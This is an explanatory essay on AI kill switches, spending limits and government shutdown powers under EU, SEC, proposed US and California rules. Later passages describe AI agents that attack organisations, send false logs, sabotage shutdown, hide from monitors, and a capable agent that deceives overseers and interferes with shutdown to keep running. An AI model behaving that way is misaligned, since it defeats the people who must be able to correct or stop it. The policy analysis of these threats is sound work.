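The limit of 200 duplicates an hour costs more on average than a limit of 50, according to the earlier calculation. But most of the money lost is the group's own, and the group may prefer a few large losses to frequent interruptions. It has much less freedom to tolerate faults that hurt its suppliers. If the agent tries to change a supplier's bank details without permission, both groups should stop it at the first attempt.

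A low-stakes tool can do without most of the safeguards on the list. For example, an office AI tool that suggests titles for internal documents needs an owner, permissions that let it only suggest titles, and a way to turn it off. It doesn't need a duty officer, drills or written restart rules. The vendor's ordinary usage history is enough of a log, and if the tool is unavailable, people can think of their own titles.

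To decide whether a tool is low-stakes, its owner can imagine that it goes wrong on a Friday evening and nobody notices until Tuesday. If the worst result is small, affects only the organisation and takes no more than an hour to repair, the short list is enough. The owner should repeat this check whenever the tool gets a new permission. For example, if someone lets the title tool email finished documents to clients, it could send a confidential report to the wrong company over the weekend.

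### What existing laws require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that make high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them and interrupt them with a stop button or similar procedure that halts them in a safe state. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. "High-risk" covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring and running critical infrastructure. An agent that pays invoices probably does not count, even if it could bankrupt a supplier.

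Article 14 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it until December 2027 at the latest for most high-risk systems and August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A deployer should check which date now applies to its system.

Financial regulators acted earlier, because automated trading can lose large sums in minutes. In 2010 the SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule that Knight Capital later broke. Brokers must have controls that block orders above preset credit or capital limits, and they must manage those controls directly and exclusively. Each broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. An automatic limit can block orders faster than a kill switch, which the rule does not mention.

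EU trading rules are more explicit. An investment firm that uses trading algorithms must have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of its unfilled orders on every market. The firm must know which algorithm and which trader or client is responsible for each order, so it can cancel some and leave the rest. Its compliance staff must be able to reach someone with access to the kill function at all times, and its real-time alerts must arrive within five seconds of the event.

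| Rule | Who must follow it | What they must be able to stop | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Makers of high-risk AI systems | The system | Spending limits, drills, restart approval |
| SEC Rule 15c3-5 | Brokers with direct access to American markets | Orders that break preset limits | Fallback, restart approval |
| EU trading rules | Firms that use trading algorithms | All unfilled orders, immediately | Independent restart approval |
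| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | The largest providers of advanced AI | The model, or one customer's access to it | Spending limits, drills, restart approval |

The trading rules come closest to matching the minimum list, but they cover the easiest case, since a firm can cancel an unfilled order without undoing anything. Most companies that deploy AI agents fall under none of the four rules, so they would adopt the list only by choice or because a customer or insurer requires it.

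### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the House of Representatives in July 2026. The bill would cover AI systems developed using more than $100 million worth of computing power. It would apply to companies that offer such a system to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it. The Secretary of Homeland Security could change both definitions, taking into account the cost to small businesses.

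These companies would have to be able to stop running a model, cut off a particular user or pattern of use, and shut the whole system down. The secretary would also have to consider requiring measures that scale with the danger: slowing the system, disabling one of its abilities, suspending it, shutting it down, or moving the work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. This resembles the controls O'Brien and colleagues proposed in 2023, with a fallback added.

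The secretary could order a company to take any necessary action after a "covered incident". Such incidents include unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage, sabotage of a lawful shutdown, concealment from a monitor, and pursuit of a goal that nobody intended. The company would have to keep the model's weights and records as evidence, warn users, and confirm that it had obeyed the order. Officials would then verify its compliance.

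A company that ignored an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, compared with up to $2 million a day for other violations. For the smallest company the bill covers, $20 million is about 15 times what it earns from its AI system in a day. For a company that earned $50 billion a year from AI, it is about 15% of a day's revenue, so defying the order might cost less than obeying it. The government could also ask a court to intervene, which such a company would probably take more seriously.

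The company would have 48 hours to petition the secretary to reconsider, and the petition would fail if the secretary did not respond within five days. The petition would not suspend the order. That is reasonable, because a dangerous system should not keep running for a week during a dispute, but it makes a mistaken order expensive. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order.

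Lieu's office presents the bill as a response to the Hugging Face break-in and the suspension of Fable 5, but the emergency power probably would not have covered either. The bill excludes incidents that occur during "structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a cybersecurity test when they attacked Hugging Face. The government could argue that breaking into a real company is no longer part of a test, and a court might agree. Congress could settle the question by stating that the exclusion ends when a system affects anyone outside the test. The power would be harder to apply to Fable 5, because nobody had shown that the model had killed anyone, done $100 million of damage or escaped control.

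The bill would not apply to the supermarket group, which uses an agent but does not sell access to one. It might still leave the group slightly worse off, since an order to the model's developer could stop the agent without much warning. The developer would have to notify users only "to the extent practicable", so the group would still need its own fallback.

### California's plan

In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most advanced models to be able to shut them down, according to a California Assembly analysis. He agreed, however, that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. In 2025 he signed a lighter law, SB 53. Its main requirements include published safety frameworks, transparency reports and a system for reporting serious incidents, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*.

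On 18 September 2026, Newsom returned to the idea of requiring a kill switch, according to *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026). *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) gave officials until 16 November to recommend changes to the law. They had to consider whether it would be feasible and effective to require a kill switch and have an independent organisation regularly check that it worked. The order did not itself require anyone to build one.

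According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), recommendations published on 18 November would require companies to have verified procedures for shutting down their models and would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI. Newsweek reports that the shutdown power would involve several layers of intervention instead of a single switch.

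Developers would have to report most serious incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, the limit the federal bill would also set. Faster reporting would help other companies protect themselves, but it would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own agents until a week after it ended.

Independent checks are useful only if the auditors don't depend on the companies they audit. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) quotes Rif Saurous of METR, who told a state Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them. The panel suggests that the state license auditors and consider assigning them to companies. A failed kill switch test could delay a profitable release, so an auditor who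 wants to be invited back may choose an easy test.

None of this is law yet. State legislators can introduce bills when they return on 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work quickly with them on "real shutdown authority".

### Whether governments should be able to order a shutdown

The main argument for such a power is that a company may be unwilling to stop a profitable system whose failures mostly hurt other people. According to Lost Coast Outpost, California's version would apply when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system. A clear law may also be better than improvisation. The government had to use an export law to suspend Fable 5, an approach the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu describes as awkward.

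The lawyer Parag Amin tells Newsweek that requiring a kill switch is no different from requiring businesses to have fire extinguishers. The comparison works well for a switch that the company controls, but less well for one that officials can order the company to use. Using a fire extinguisher by mistake does little harm, while an unnecessary order to shut down a widely used model could interrupt hospitals, banks and thousands of smaller businesses at once.

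Officials can make such mistakes, and the suspension of Fable 5 may have been one. They might also use the power to punish a company they dislike. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, on which courts have disagreed, shows why a company might fear an official who could turn off its products.

The power may also fail when people need it most. Colgan and colleagues imagine a medium-sized firm that licenses a leading developer's model, adapts it for cybersecurity work and runs it in a rented data centre. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, while sending the firm false logs. The firm probably earns much less than $500 million from the agent, so the House bill would not cover the firm unless the secretary had widened the definition. Officials could order the developer to act, but the developer has no control over the adapted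 agent and could not switch it off. Colgan and colleagues think the realistic option in such a case is to go to court, which takes time.

The obstacles to a shutdown may share a cause. A capable agent that wanted to keep running might deceive the people who could order a shutdown, falsify the information they see and interfere with the computers that would carry out the order. In an ordinary failure or a case of human misuse, by contrast, officials can order the system's owner to act. A government order therefore helps most when the owner can stop the system but refuses to, and much less when the owner has lost control of it.

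Britain refused to adopt a kill switch, and Hale quotes the objection that the danger would come from American systems. Britain could not expect its own switch to control every dangerous system in the world, but that is a poor reason for a British hospital or bank to have no way of stopping the systems it runs, or for Britain to have no power over data centres on its own territory.

There is a good case for requiring the largest developers to be able to stop their models, and a more qualified one for letting governments order them to. An order would be easier to justify if officials first gave the company a short deadline to act, chose the narrowest measure that would work and put their evidence in writing. It should also expire after perhaps a week unless a court extended it. The House bill calls for proportionate action and allows appeals, but it sets no expiry date and no conditions for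 turning a system back on.

Governments would also have to practise shutdowns. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* points out that a law can authorise a shutdown in one sentence, but it is much harder to establish what evidence would trigger one, who could act on it and whether anyone has tested the procedure. Officials could start by phoning each large developer in the middle of the night to check whether they can reach someone able to stop a model.
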